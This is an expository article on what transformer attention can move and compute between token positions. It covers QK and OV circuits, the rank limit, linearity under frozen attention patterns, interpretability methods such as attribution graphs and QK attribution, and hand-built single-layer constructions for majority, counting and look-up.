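# What attention in transformers can represent and compute across token positions

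## How is a transformer built, and where do token positions interact?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, keeps one vector of numbers for each position, and revises those vectors over a fixed number of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, to replace networks that processed a sentence one word at a time. This version had an encoder, which took in the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. Later language models mostly dropped the encoder. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA among the decoders.

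Attention is the only operation in a decoder that moves information between token positions; every other component processes each position separately. Whether a transformer can count, look up an earlier word, keep a running estimate or follow a game move by move therefore depends heavily on what attention can transfer and how many rounds of transfer the layers allow.

### A sentence on its way through a decoder

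*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Suppose a model has received "My grandma makes the best apple" and has to predict the next word.

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens. Splitting the full sentence into characters would give 36 tokens. Splitting it into words would give about seven, but this requires an enormous vocabulary and fails on words outside it. Models in use instead have a vocabulary of frequent word fragments, in which common words remain whole. We assume that each of the six words here is one token, so the input has six token positions.

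The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The residual stream at position $i$, written $x_i$, starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

The embeddings alone do not record word order. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, without a mask, shuffling the inputs to attention only shuffles its outputs in the same way. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a vector that depends on position to each embedding. Many newer models instead use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the embeddings and applies a position-dependent rotation to the vectors that attention compares.

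A layer has two parts, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A normalisation step precedes each part. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales with learned constants; the common variant, root mean square normalisation, skips the subtraction. After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which should be high for "pie" at position 6.

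OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes for one openly available decoder:

| Symbol | Meaning | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | token positions in the input | up to 131,072 |
| $L$ | layers | 36 |
| $d$ | numbers in the residual stream at one position | 2,880 |
| $H$ | attention heads per layer | 64 |
| $d_h$ | numbers in one head's query, key or value | 64 |
| $\lvert V\rvert$ | tokens in the vocabulary | 201,088 |

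If we change "grandma" to "grandpa", attention is the only one of these parts that can pass the change on to position 6. The embedding at position 6 stays the same because the token there is still "apple". Normalisation computes its mean and deviation over the entries of a single position's vector. Vaswani and colleagues describe the MLP as applied to each position "separately and identically", and the unembedding works the same way. In gpt-oss, the MLP is a set of 128 smaller networks, and a router selects four of them for each token based on that token's own vector.

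*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. At best, it can reproduce bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Adding MLPs without attention would not help, because the prediction after "apple" would still depend only on "apple" and perhaps its position. Attention moves all the information between positions, but its weights make up less than one per cent of gpt-oss-120b (0.96 billion of 116.8 billion parameters).

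### The attention formula

An attention layer consists of several heads. Take one head, and let $\hat{x}_i$ be the normalised residual stream at position $i$. The head computes three vectors at every position, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q\,\hat{x}_i, \qquad k_j = W_K\,\hat{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\,\hat{x}_j .$$

Here $i$ stands for the position that reads and $j$ for the position it reads from. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns; training sets them, and they are the same at every position. The head then scores each pair of positions and converts the scores into weights:

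$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d_h} & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i \end{cases} \qquad\qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp(s_{im})} .$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. For a given $i$ they are non-negative and sum to one. The head's output is a weighted sum of values, which an output matrix $W_O$, with $d$ rows and $d_h$ columns, maps back to the width of the stream. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads:

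$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j , \qquad\qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{(h)} .$$

Suppose a head at position 3, "makes", has scaled scores of 0 for "My", 2 for "grandma" and 1 for "makes". The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so two thirds of what the head adds at "makes" comes from the value vector of "grandma". $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (the QK circuit) affect only the weights, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ (the OV circuit) affect only the content being weighted.

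The division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny. They also wrote the layer differently, concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the result is exactly the sum above. Each head in a layer therefore adds its own term independently of the others.

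Real models vary this design. With rotary encoding, the score becomes the product of the query with a rotated key, where the rotation depends only on the distance between $i$ and $j$. In gpt-oss, each head also has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, so its weights can sum to less than one and the head can read almost nothing from any position. Neither change adds another way for information to move between positions.

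How much can one position influence another through a head? Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, differentiate the head's output with respect to an earlier position $j$:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial \hat{x}_j} = A_{ij}\, W_O \left[ W_V + \frac{(v_j - \bar{v}_i)\, q_i^{\top} W_K}{\sqrt{d_h}} \right], \qquad \bar{v}_i = \sum_{m \le i} A_{im} v_m .$$

The first term in the bracket is the effect through the value at $j$, and the second is the effect through its key. Both are multiplied by $A_{ij}$. Xu and colleagues chain this through the layers to prove that if no sequence of attention steps leads from one position to another, the derivative between them is zero. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-verification system.

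A derivative describes only the effect of small changes. The key at $j$ is computed from the content at $j$, so a large change to that content can raise the attention weight on $j$. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a position a weight of about two billionths on one input, yet a different value at that position flips the output. A tiny attention weight on one input is therefore poor evidence that the position has no influence, although any influence it has still passes through attention.

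The result also depends on attention being the only layer type that mixes positions. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which carry information across positions through recurrence instead.

### The causal mask and fixed depth

The value $-\infty$ in the score is the causal mask. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, a position gives no weight to anything after it. Phuong and Hutter note that, in one layer, the outputs up to position $t$ therefore depend only on the inputs up to $t$. The same then holds for any stack of layers, so the vector at "makes" does not depend on the later token "apple".

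During training, one pass over a text of $n$ tokens yields a fair next-token prediction at every position, because no position has access to the token it must predict. During generation, when the model appends "pie", the vectors at the first six positions don't change, so software can store their keys and values and compute only the new position.

Within a layer, every position needs only the vectors that the previous layer produced, so a chip can work on all positions at once. A recurrent network computes each state $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ and the current token, so it must process $n$ tokens one after another. Vaswani and colleagues put the number of sequential operations at $O(n)$ for a recurrent layer and a constant $O(1)$ for an attention layer. However, attention's total work grows faster with sequence length, as $n^2 d$ compared with $n d^2$ for recurrence, where $d$ is the vector dimension.

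A transformer's fixed number of layers also limits how many attention steps can follow one another. The input of gpt-oss-120b goes through 36 layers whether it has six tokens or a hundred thousand, so no chain of attention steps in one pass can be longer than 36. Every second attention layer in that model reads only a window of 128 tokens, so only half the layers can read directly over longer distances. Information can also travel in stages, from one position to an intermediate one and then, in a later layer, to another. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the effect of deleting a piece of the prompt travelled directly, in a single attention step, to the positions that predict the output. The median was 71%.

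Kolaitis and Sengupta say that theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits of limited depth, rather than with machines that process one symbol after another, because of this parallel, fixed-depth form. The comparison matters most for state tracking, where each update applies to the result of the one before. A decoder can still get more sequential steps by writing a token, appending it to the input and running again.

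### Expressivity, learnability and mechanism

The formula leaves open three questions about what a transformer will do. Expressivity is whether some setting of the weights computes a given function. Learnability is whether training reaches such a setting. Mechanism, which interpretability research studies, is how a particular trained model produces its answers. People often cite evidence about one of these questions as if it settled another.

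We can prove that a transformer can express a function by constructing one that computes it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for such constructions. A simple example is majority, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are zero, all scores are equal, and the last position averages the values evenly over the whole string. If the value is $+1$ for a one and $-1$ for a zero, the average is positive exactly when there are more ones. Proving that no transformer can compute a function is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible setting of the weights. The usual method is to show that some class of circuits with known limits can compute anything a transformer can.

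Such proofs hold for the transformer they assume, and small details can matter. Layer normalisation divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$, and Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, report that every implementation they know of sets $\varepsilon$ above zero. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that with $\varepsilon$ above zero and bounded weights, the only yes-or-no functions of bit strings that a transformer can recognise at all lengths with a fixed margin of confidence are the constant ones. In the majority construction, for example, 5,001 ones and 5,000 zeros give an average of 1/10,001, which has the right sign, but the margin shrinks as the string grows. Theorists who require only the correct sign can therefore disagree with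 those who require a margin about whether the same network recognises a function.

Showing what transformers can learn requires training runs or theorems about training. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learned on 19 tasks. In one set of experiments, they trained four-layer models on inputs of size 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples and five random seeds per setting. The models learned majority, and in a separate experiment, models trained on strings of up to 32 bits still solved it at 256. The models did not learn parity (whether the number of ones is even) and failed even on their training data. Altabaa and colleagues read this as a failure of optimisation rather than of expressivity. That seems right, because a model that could represent the function but not extend it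 to new strings would still fit its training examples.

Across the suite, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. The theory based on TC0, a class of constant-depth circuits with majority gates, rates 17 of the 19 tasks as easy and matched the outcome of this first set of experiments on 10. The mismatches count only weakly against the theory, because TC0 is an upper limit on what transformers can compute, and "easy" means only that this limit doesn't rule the task out.

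Kövér and colleagues offer an explanation for why training fails to find parity, a function for which flipping any single bit of any string changes the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0$, where suitable weights do exist, they prove that the weights that compute such functions occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so a random starting point almost surely misses them. This theorem covers only the start of training. The evidence that training doesn't reach those weights later is empirical, since the bias towards less sensitive functions persisted in their experiments. A failed training run is also weaker evidence than an impossibility proof, because another training recipe might work. Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks needed different positional encodings before a model could handle longer inputs.

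Identifying the mechanism a trained model uses requires evidence from inside the model, preferably from interventions in which researchers change an internal vector and check whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues combined correlational and causal evidence of this kind and concluded that their model stored intermediate results at selected token positions.

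Looking at attention patterns alone is riskier. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a four-layer model that was trained to copy strings of brackets and does so with over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads put their attention weight on closing brackets, a clear pattern that does not help with copying. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any attention pattern can belong to a head whose output does not depend at all on the position it attends to, for instance because $W_O W_V$ is zero.

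A solution built by hand for a proof can help researchers decide what to look for in a trained model. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports that a model trained on a task of repeated look-ups had attention patterns that closely matched the hand-built solution in the paper's proof. This first comparison used one model and one input, and the paper calls it suggestive but "not conclusive".

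## What does one attention head send from one position to another?

A head's output at a position is a weighted sum of value vectors, mapped back to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues rearrange this formula so that each position the head reads from has its own term. Substituting $v_j = W_V\hat{x}_j$ and moving $W_O$ inside the sum gives

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \hat{x}_j , \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

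We call position $j$ the source and position $i$ the destination. A source sends its normalised vector, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every pair of positions. The attention weight then scales the result.

The scores simplify in the same way:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \hat{x}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} , \qquad\qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K .$$

A head's four matrices affect its output only through two products, one for the QK circuit and one for the OV circuit. Rotary encoding in effect gives the head a different QK matrix for each distance between positions, but it does not change $W_{OV}$. Some models also add constant bias terms, which Elhage and colleagues omit because an extra coordinate that always equals one can reproduce them.

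If we stack the vectors of all $n$ positions as the rows of a matrix $X$, the whole head becomes

$$h(X) = A\, X\, W_{OV}^{\top} = (A \otimes W_{OV})\, X .$$

The tensor product $A \otimes W_{OV}$ is shorthand for multiplying $X$ on two different sides. $A$ mixes the rows, which moves information between positions, and $W_{OV}$ acts on each row separately, which changes the content. The usual three steps of computing values, averaging them and projecting back are the factors of this product:

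$$(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V) = A \otimes W_O W_V .$$

It makes no difference whether the head transforms each vector and then averages, or averages first and transforms the average.

### The rank limit

$W_V$ compresses the $d$ numbers in a source's vector to $d_h$ numbers, and $W_O$ expands them back to $d$. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes in a short proof that the product $W_{OV}$ therefore has rank at most $d_h$. In gpt-oss-120b, where $d$ is 2,880 and $d_h$ is 64, there are at least 2,816 independent directions in which changing the source's vector doesn't affect the content a head sends. Everything the head writes lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

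Sixty-four dimensions are still enough for one head to do several unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three. It attends from the end of a year to its beginning ("776" to "1"), from the end of a split word to its beginning ("ability" to "interpret"), and from one line break to the previous one. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. A head can write its different messages in different directions, whereas a single MLP neuron can write in only one, so later layers need other neurons to tell that neuron's different meanings apart.

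It is less clear how many dimensions a typical behaviour needs. A head that responds to one word by promoting another could use just one dimension, whereas copying arbitrary words takes many. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for separate low- and high-dimensional groups in an 18-layer model, but found a continuous range of sizes. They describe the work as preliminary.

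The same limit applies to $W_{QK}$, so it also restricts how finely a head can match a destination with a source. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained single heads on a matching task. Each of 16 sources carried a label and two hidden variables, and the destination carried the variables of one of those sources. The head had to output the matching source's label. It kept the variables' components apart when the two variables together had no more dimensions than a query or key. With more dimensions, it packed the components into overlapping directions, so a component of one variable also affected the match on the other. The heads generally reached 99% accuracy, but this fell to around 85% for continuous variables with eight-dimensional queries and keys. A head can evidently match on somewhat more dimensions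 than its rank, but with interference between them.

### What exactly is linear

If the attention pattern $A$ is fixed, the head is a linear function of the vectors it receives, so $h(X + Y) = h(X) + h(Y)$ and $h(cX) = c\,h(X)$. *GatedV* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) notes that attention as a whole is nonlinear, because the weights depend on the same input. Each score is a product of two of these vectors, so doubling all of them multiplies every score by four. The softmax is also nonlinear.

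Normalisation is another source of nonlinearity. With root mean square normalisation, the vector that the head receives is

$$\hat{x}_j = \frac{\gamma \odot x_j}{r_j} , \qquad\qquad r_j = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{k} x_{jk}^2 + \varepsilon} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned vector of scaling factors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Take a stream with only two entries, (3, 4), and ignore $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. Normalising it gives about (0.85, 1.13), and normalising (6, 8) gives exactly the same, so doubling the stream does not double what the head sends. Changes in a direction the head ignores can matter too. If the head reads only the first entry and we raise the second from 4 to 40, the normalised first entry drops from 0.85 to 0.11.

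Normalisation has only a limited effect on linearity, however, because $r_j$ is a single positive number for each position. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the normalisation, including the subtraction of the mean in layer normalisation, into the neighbouring matrices. The transmitted vector is then a linear function of the source's residual stream, divided by $r_j$. This division can change the vector's length but not its direction.

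The linearity applies to the residual stream at the layer where the head reads. In later layers, that stream contains the outputs of earlier MLPs and attention layers, so the content sent is usually a highly nonlinear function of the original tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose a head reads three sources, none of which is the destination. For simplicity, let $W_O$ be the identity, so that the values are also the content sent. The values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.389$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are 7.389/9.389 ≈ 0.787 for the first source and 1/9.389 ≈ 0.107 for each of the others. The output is

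$$0.787\,(1,0) + 0.107\,(0,1) + 0.107\,(1,1) \approx (0.893,\ 0.213) .$$

The table shows what happens if we change only the first source.

| Change to the first source | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | (0.893, 0.213) |
| value doubled to (2, 0) | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | (1.680, 0.213) |
| value doubled again to (4, 0) | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | (3.254, 0.213) |
| score doubled to 4 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | (0.982, 0.035) |
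| score doubled again to 8 | 0.999, 0.000, 0.000 | (1.000, 0.001) |
| value and score both doubled | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | (1.947, 0.035) |

Doubling the first source's value doubles its contribution and leaves the others unchanged, so with repeated doubling the output can grow without limit. Doubling the first source's score instead raises its contribution by less than a quarter and cuts the other two to about a sixth of what they were. Raising the score further only moves the output closer to the first source's value, (1, 0), because a weighted average of the three values always lies within the triangle they form.

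The last row shows the output of a real head when the first source's normalised vector doubles. Its key and value both come from that vector, so the score and the value both double. The output changes from (0.893, 0.213) to (1.947, 0.035), which no linear rule for the whole head would produce.

### Content from the source, weight from the pair

The term $W_{OV}\hat{x}_j$ does not depend on the destination position $i$. The destination's content can affect only how much of this vector arrives, so two destinations that read the same source through the same head receive copies that differ only in size.

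Elhage and colleagues found errors in one-layer models that occur because a head sends the same content from a source position to every destination. A head can learn to raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The source is "keep" and the destination is "in" or "at". Since both destinations receive the same content from "keep", a head that promotes the two correct phrases must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Separate heads for the two phrases would avoid the error. An MLP after the attention layer could also avoid it, because it can combine the incoming content nonlinearly with what the destination already holds.

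When the attention pattern is fixed, a head adds up the messages from different sources, so it cannot send a message for "grandma" and "apple" together that differs from the sum of their separate messages. The sources do interact through the softmax, where a higher score for one lowers the weight on the others, but this changes only the size of each message, not its direction.

One head also cannot add content from one source and subtract the same content from another, because its attention weights are never negative. $W_{OV}$ can reverse the sign of what the head writes, but only for every source together. A second head with the opposite sign can do the subtraction. Jermyn and colleagues found many features that combined several heads to read the present token positively and the previous one negatively.

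Because the softmax makes the weights sum to one, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no source is useful. In a language model trained as a baseline in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. The first token may still send little. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads use certain tokens as resting positions and that the value vectors there are small, so they multiply each weight by the length of the value vector when they plot attention patterns. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by how far the vector they write, $A_{ij}W_O v_j$, points towards the right answer. The paper proves that this reduces to scoring by attention weight when the OV output is the same at every position, which is rarely a safe assumption.

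All of this assumes the standard design, and some newer designs depart from it. Yu and Zhou apply a nonlinear function to each value before the averaging. The content still depends only on the source, but it is no longer linear in the source's vector. In a 26-million-parameter model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 20.2 to 19.7. In smaller models, rescaling and shifting the values by fixed amounts did not reproduce the full gain.

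Qiu and colleagues instead multiply the averaged values by a gate, a vector $g_i$ of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes at the destination. The content that arrives from source $j$ is then $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g_i)\,W_V\hat{x}_j$, so the gate can weaken or block parts of it depending on the destination. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the added nonlinearity and partly to the gate's ability to shut off most of the output. The plain linear form therefore seems to make standard models slightly less accurate, though much easier to analyse.

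### Freezing the attention pattern

Elhage and colleagues used the linearity to take apart a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs. Let $T$ hold the input tokens, one per row, each as a vector with a single one in it, and let $W_E$ and $W_U$ be the embedding and unembedding matrices. Multiplying out the layers, and leaving normalisation aside, gives the scores for the next token as a sum over paths:

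$$\Big( \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \; + \; \sum_{h} A^{(h)} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{(h)} W_E \Big)\, T .$$

The term $W_U W_E$ is the path that skips attention and can use only the current token. Each remaining term is the path through one head. The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^{(h)} W_E$ lists, for every possible source token, how much the head would raise or lower the logit of every possible next token if it attended to that source token. In deeper models, the expansion also contains paths that pass through several heads in sequence.

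With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for ways to summarise it. A head that copies should raise the probability of the token it reads, and a matrix that does this tends to have positive eigenvalues. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. They warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some tokens it reads, so the measure is good evidence of copying but doesn't prove it.

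"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also describes the expansion as a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the recorded patterns in place of newly computed ones. In an attention-only model without normalisation, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this trick to full language models. They replaced the MLPs with a trained substitute built from features, directions in the model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognisable concept and of which only a few are active at a time. On a given prompt, they also froze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. Every feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and an attribution graph records these as edges. Suppose a feature with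 direction $u_f$ is active with strength $a_f$ at source $j$, and a later feature at destination $i$ reads along direction $w_g$. Apart from the frozen denominators, head $h$ contributes

$$a_f \; A^{(h)}_{ij} \; w_g^{\top} W_{OV}^{(h)} u_f$$

to the input of the later feature. Ameisen and colleagues used such graphs to trace, for instance, how a small 18-layer language model completes an acronym from the initials of the words before it. They tested the graphs by changing features and checking the effects. The predictions were reasonably good one layer later, but errors built up over further layers. They suspect that leaving out the normalisation denominators explains why the sizes of the effects were so far off.

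Because attention is frozen, the graph treats $A_{ij}$ as a given number and doesn't explain where it came from. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends on a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This is correct but unhelpful, because it doesn't explain why the head attended to "Sally" and not to some other word. The problem is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt and omits the step that picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

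### Explaining the pattern itself

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers added the missing part. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a score is bilinear, meaning linear in the destination's vector when the source's is fixed and the other way round. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a vector as a sum of a few active features, and insert the sums into the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the result, which in the notation used here is

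$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_f\, b_g \; u_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_g \; + \; \text{remaining terms} ,$$

where $a_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ at the destination and $b_g$ the strength of feature $g$ at the source. The remaining terms contain biases and, in the version by Kamath and colleagues, whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Each term of the double sum is one QK attribution, and sorting them by size shows which pairs of features made the score high or low. The number of pairs can be large. With a hundred active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 of them.

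For the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues identified the heads that carried the edge from "Sally". The attributions for these heads combined a tendency to attend to any name with a tendency to attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where these heads used it to compute attention. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads, and they suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

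In the multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature was active at the option 1945, and heads at the end of the prompt attended to that option. Adding the feature to a wrong option and reducing it at the right one shifted the model's answer toward the wrong option.

Another prompt is a request in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (large). As the heads move information between positions, they turn features for "small" into features for "large". A feature for "opposite" at the destination helps direct their attention, and when Kamath and colleagues suppressed it, the model gave synonyms of "petit" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports the reverse case, in which the OV circuits of a few heads map a group of "large" features linearly to a group of "small" ones. A linear map is therefore enough for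 at least some changes of meaning.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found two sets of heads that attend from the colour word back to "banana". One set attends when the colour matches the banana and the other when it doesn't, and each writes different information to the colour word's position. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from an incorrect one.

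This mechanism uses the split between the two circuits. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "banana" is the same whether the next words describe it as yellow or red, so each head has the same content to send. The comparison has to happen in the score, where features of the two positions are multiplied together. Its result reaches the destination as a difference in how much each head sends.

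*HeadVis* found a similar split between attention scores and the OV circuit in a head that helps with rhymes. At the second part of the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". The scores match the vowel sounds, while the OV circuit copies the line break. In another head, Luger and colleagues measured how $W_Q$ and $W_K$ change the similarity between the names of countries and cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the projections, the average similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, while the average for foreign cities is close to zero. In 98% of 185 test sentences that each listed four cities in a country and one outside it, the country's name attended most to the foreign city.

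The algebra separates the two circuits, but training may still shape them together. Jermyn and colleagues trained one set of features to capture both where information moves and what information moves, and another set without regard to attention. The first set generally did better, which they take as evidence that the two circuits are coupled. The coupling is loose, however. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that the features that matter most for a head's output may not be the ones that determine its attention.

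QK attribution also has gaps. With rotary encoding, scores depend partly on positions, which the features in the residual stream do not contain, and the method has to approximate normalisation with a linear map. The autoencoder's errors also leave some of the explanation missing. In the multiple-choice example, they hid how the "correct answer" feature at 1945 arose. Attributions for individual examples can also suggest a rule that is too broad. For the head that links the two parts of a year, they were consistent with the head attending strongly for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it did so only up to 1986.

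A more basic difficulty is that QK attribution explains individual scores, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores compare. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they still have to inspect them manually to find which competing positions mattered. In the three-source example, raising the first score from 2 to 4 cut the weight of each other source from 0.107 to 0.018, although the scores of those sources, and hence the attributions for those scores, did not change. A head could use this competition to attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Luger and colleagues do not yet know how often heads do this, because their case studies examine one pair of positions at a time.

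## What can a single attention layer compute, and what is beyond it?

A single attention layer can average over the whole input, compare a count with a threshold, and fetch the content of one chosen position. It is limited because softmax spreads its weight more thinly as the input gets longer, and because each head reduces everything it reads to a few dozen numbers.

### Averages, counts and look-ups

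The majority construction described earlier needs only one head with $d_h = 1$. Suppose the stream has two entries at each position. The first holds $+1$ for a one and $-1$ for a zero, and the second is empty. Leaving normalisation aside, the weights are

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

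The last position writes the average into the second entry (0.2 for the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), and the MLP only has to check its sign.

A small change turns this into a test for at least $k$ ones. The value is 1 for a one and 0 for a zero, minus $k - \tfrac12$ at the first position. If $c$ of the $n$ bits are ones, the average is $(c - k + \tfrac12)/n$, which is positive exactly when $c \ge k$. Recovering $c$ itself is harder because, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) put it in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, "attention does not count; it averages". Their construction needs a second attention layer to look up the position whose number equals $c$.

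For a look-up, suppose position $i$ already holds the number $t_i$ of the position it should read. Let four entries of its stream be $(t_i,\, 1,\, i,\, i^2)$, and let other entries hold the content to fetch. The QK circuit ignores those other entries, and on the first four it uses

$$W_Q = \gamma \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

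where the constant $\gamma$ absorbs the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = \gamma\,(2 t_i j - j^2) = \gamma\, t_i^2 - \gamma\,(j - t_i)^2 .$$

The term $\gamma t_i^2$ is the same for every source, so it cancels in the softmax. The target's score is higher than its two neighbours' scores by $\gamma$, higher than the next two positions' scores by $4\gamma$, and so on. With $\gamma = 5$, the target gets a weight of about 0.987 and each neighbour about 0.007, however long the input is. Yang and colleagues prove that the output differs from the target's value by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value, which is under 3% of the largest value when $\gamma = 5$.

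A head can also fetch several positions at once. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) defines a task in which each position in an input of length $n$ specifies $q$ others, anywhere in the input, and must output the average of their vectors. One head can closely approximate this average if its width grows in proportion to $q \log n$. The width times the precision must be at least proportional to $q$, so the construction is close to the best possible. A recurrent network needs a hidden state of at least order $n$ bits for the same task, since it may have to store the whole sequence before it reads which positions to average.

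### Hard attention and when softmax can imitate it

Proofs are often easier with hard attention, which reads only from the positions with the highest score. If positions tie, unique-hard attention puts all the weight on the leftmost or rightmost of them, while average-hard attention divides it equally among them. For scores of 2, 5, 5 and 1, leftmost unique-hard attention gives weights of 0, 1, 0 and 0, average-hard attention gives 0, ½, ½ and 0, and softmax gives 0.024, 0.484, 0.484 and 0.009. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that only softmax is widely used in practice.

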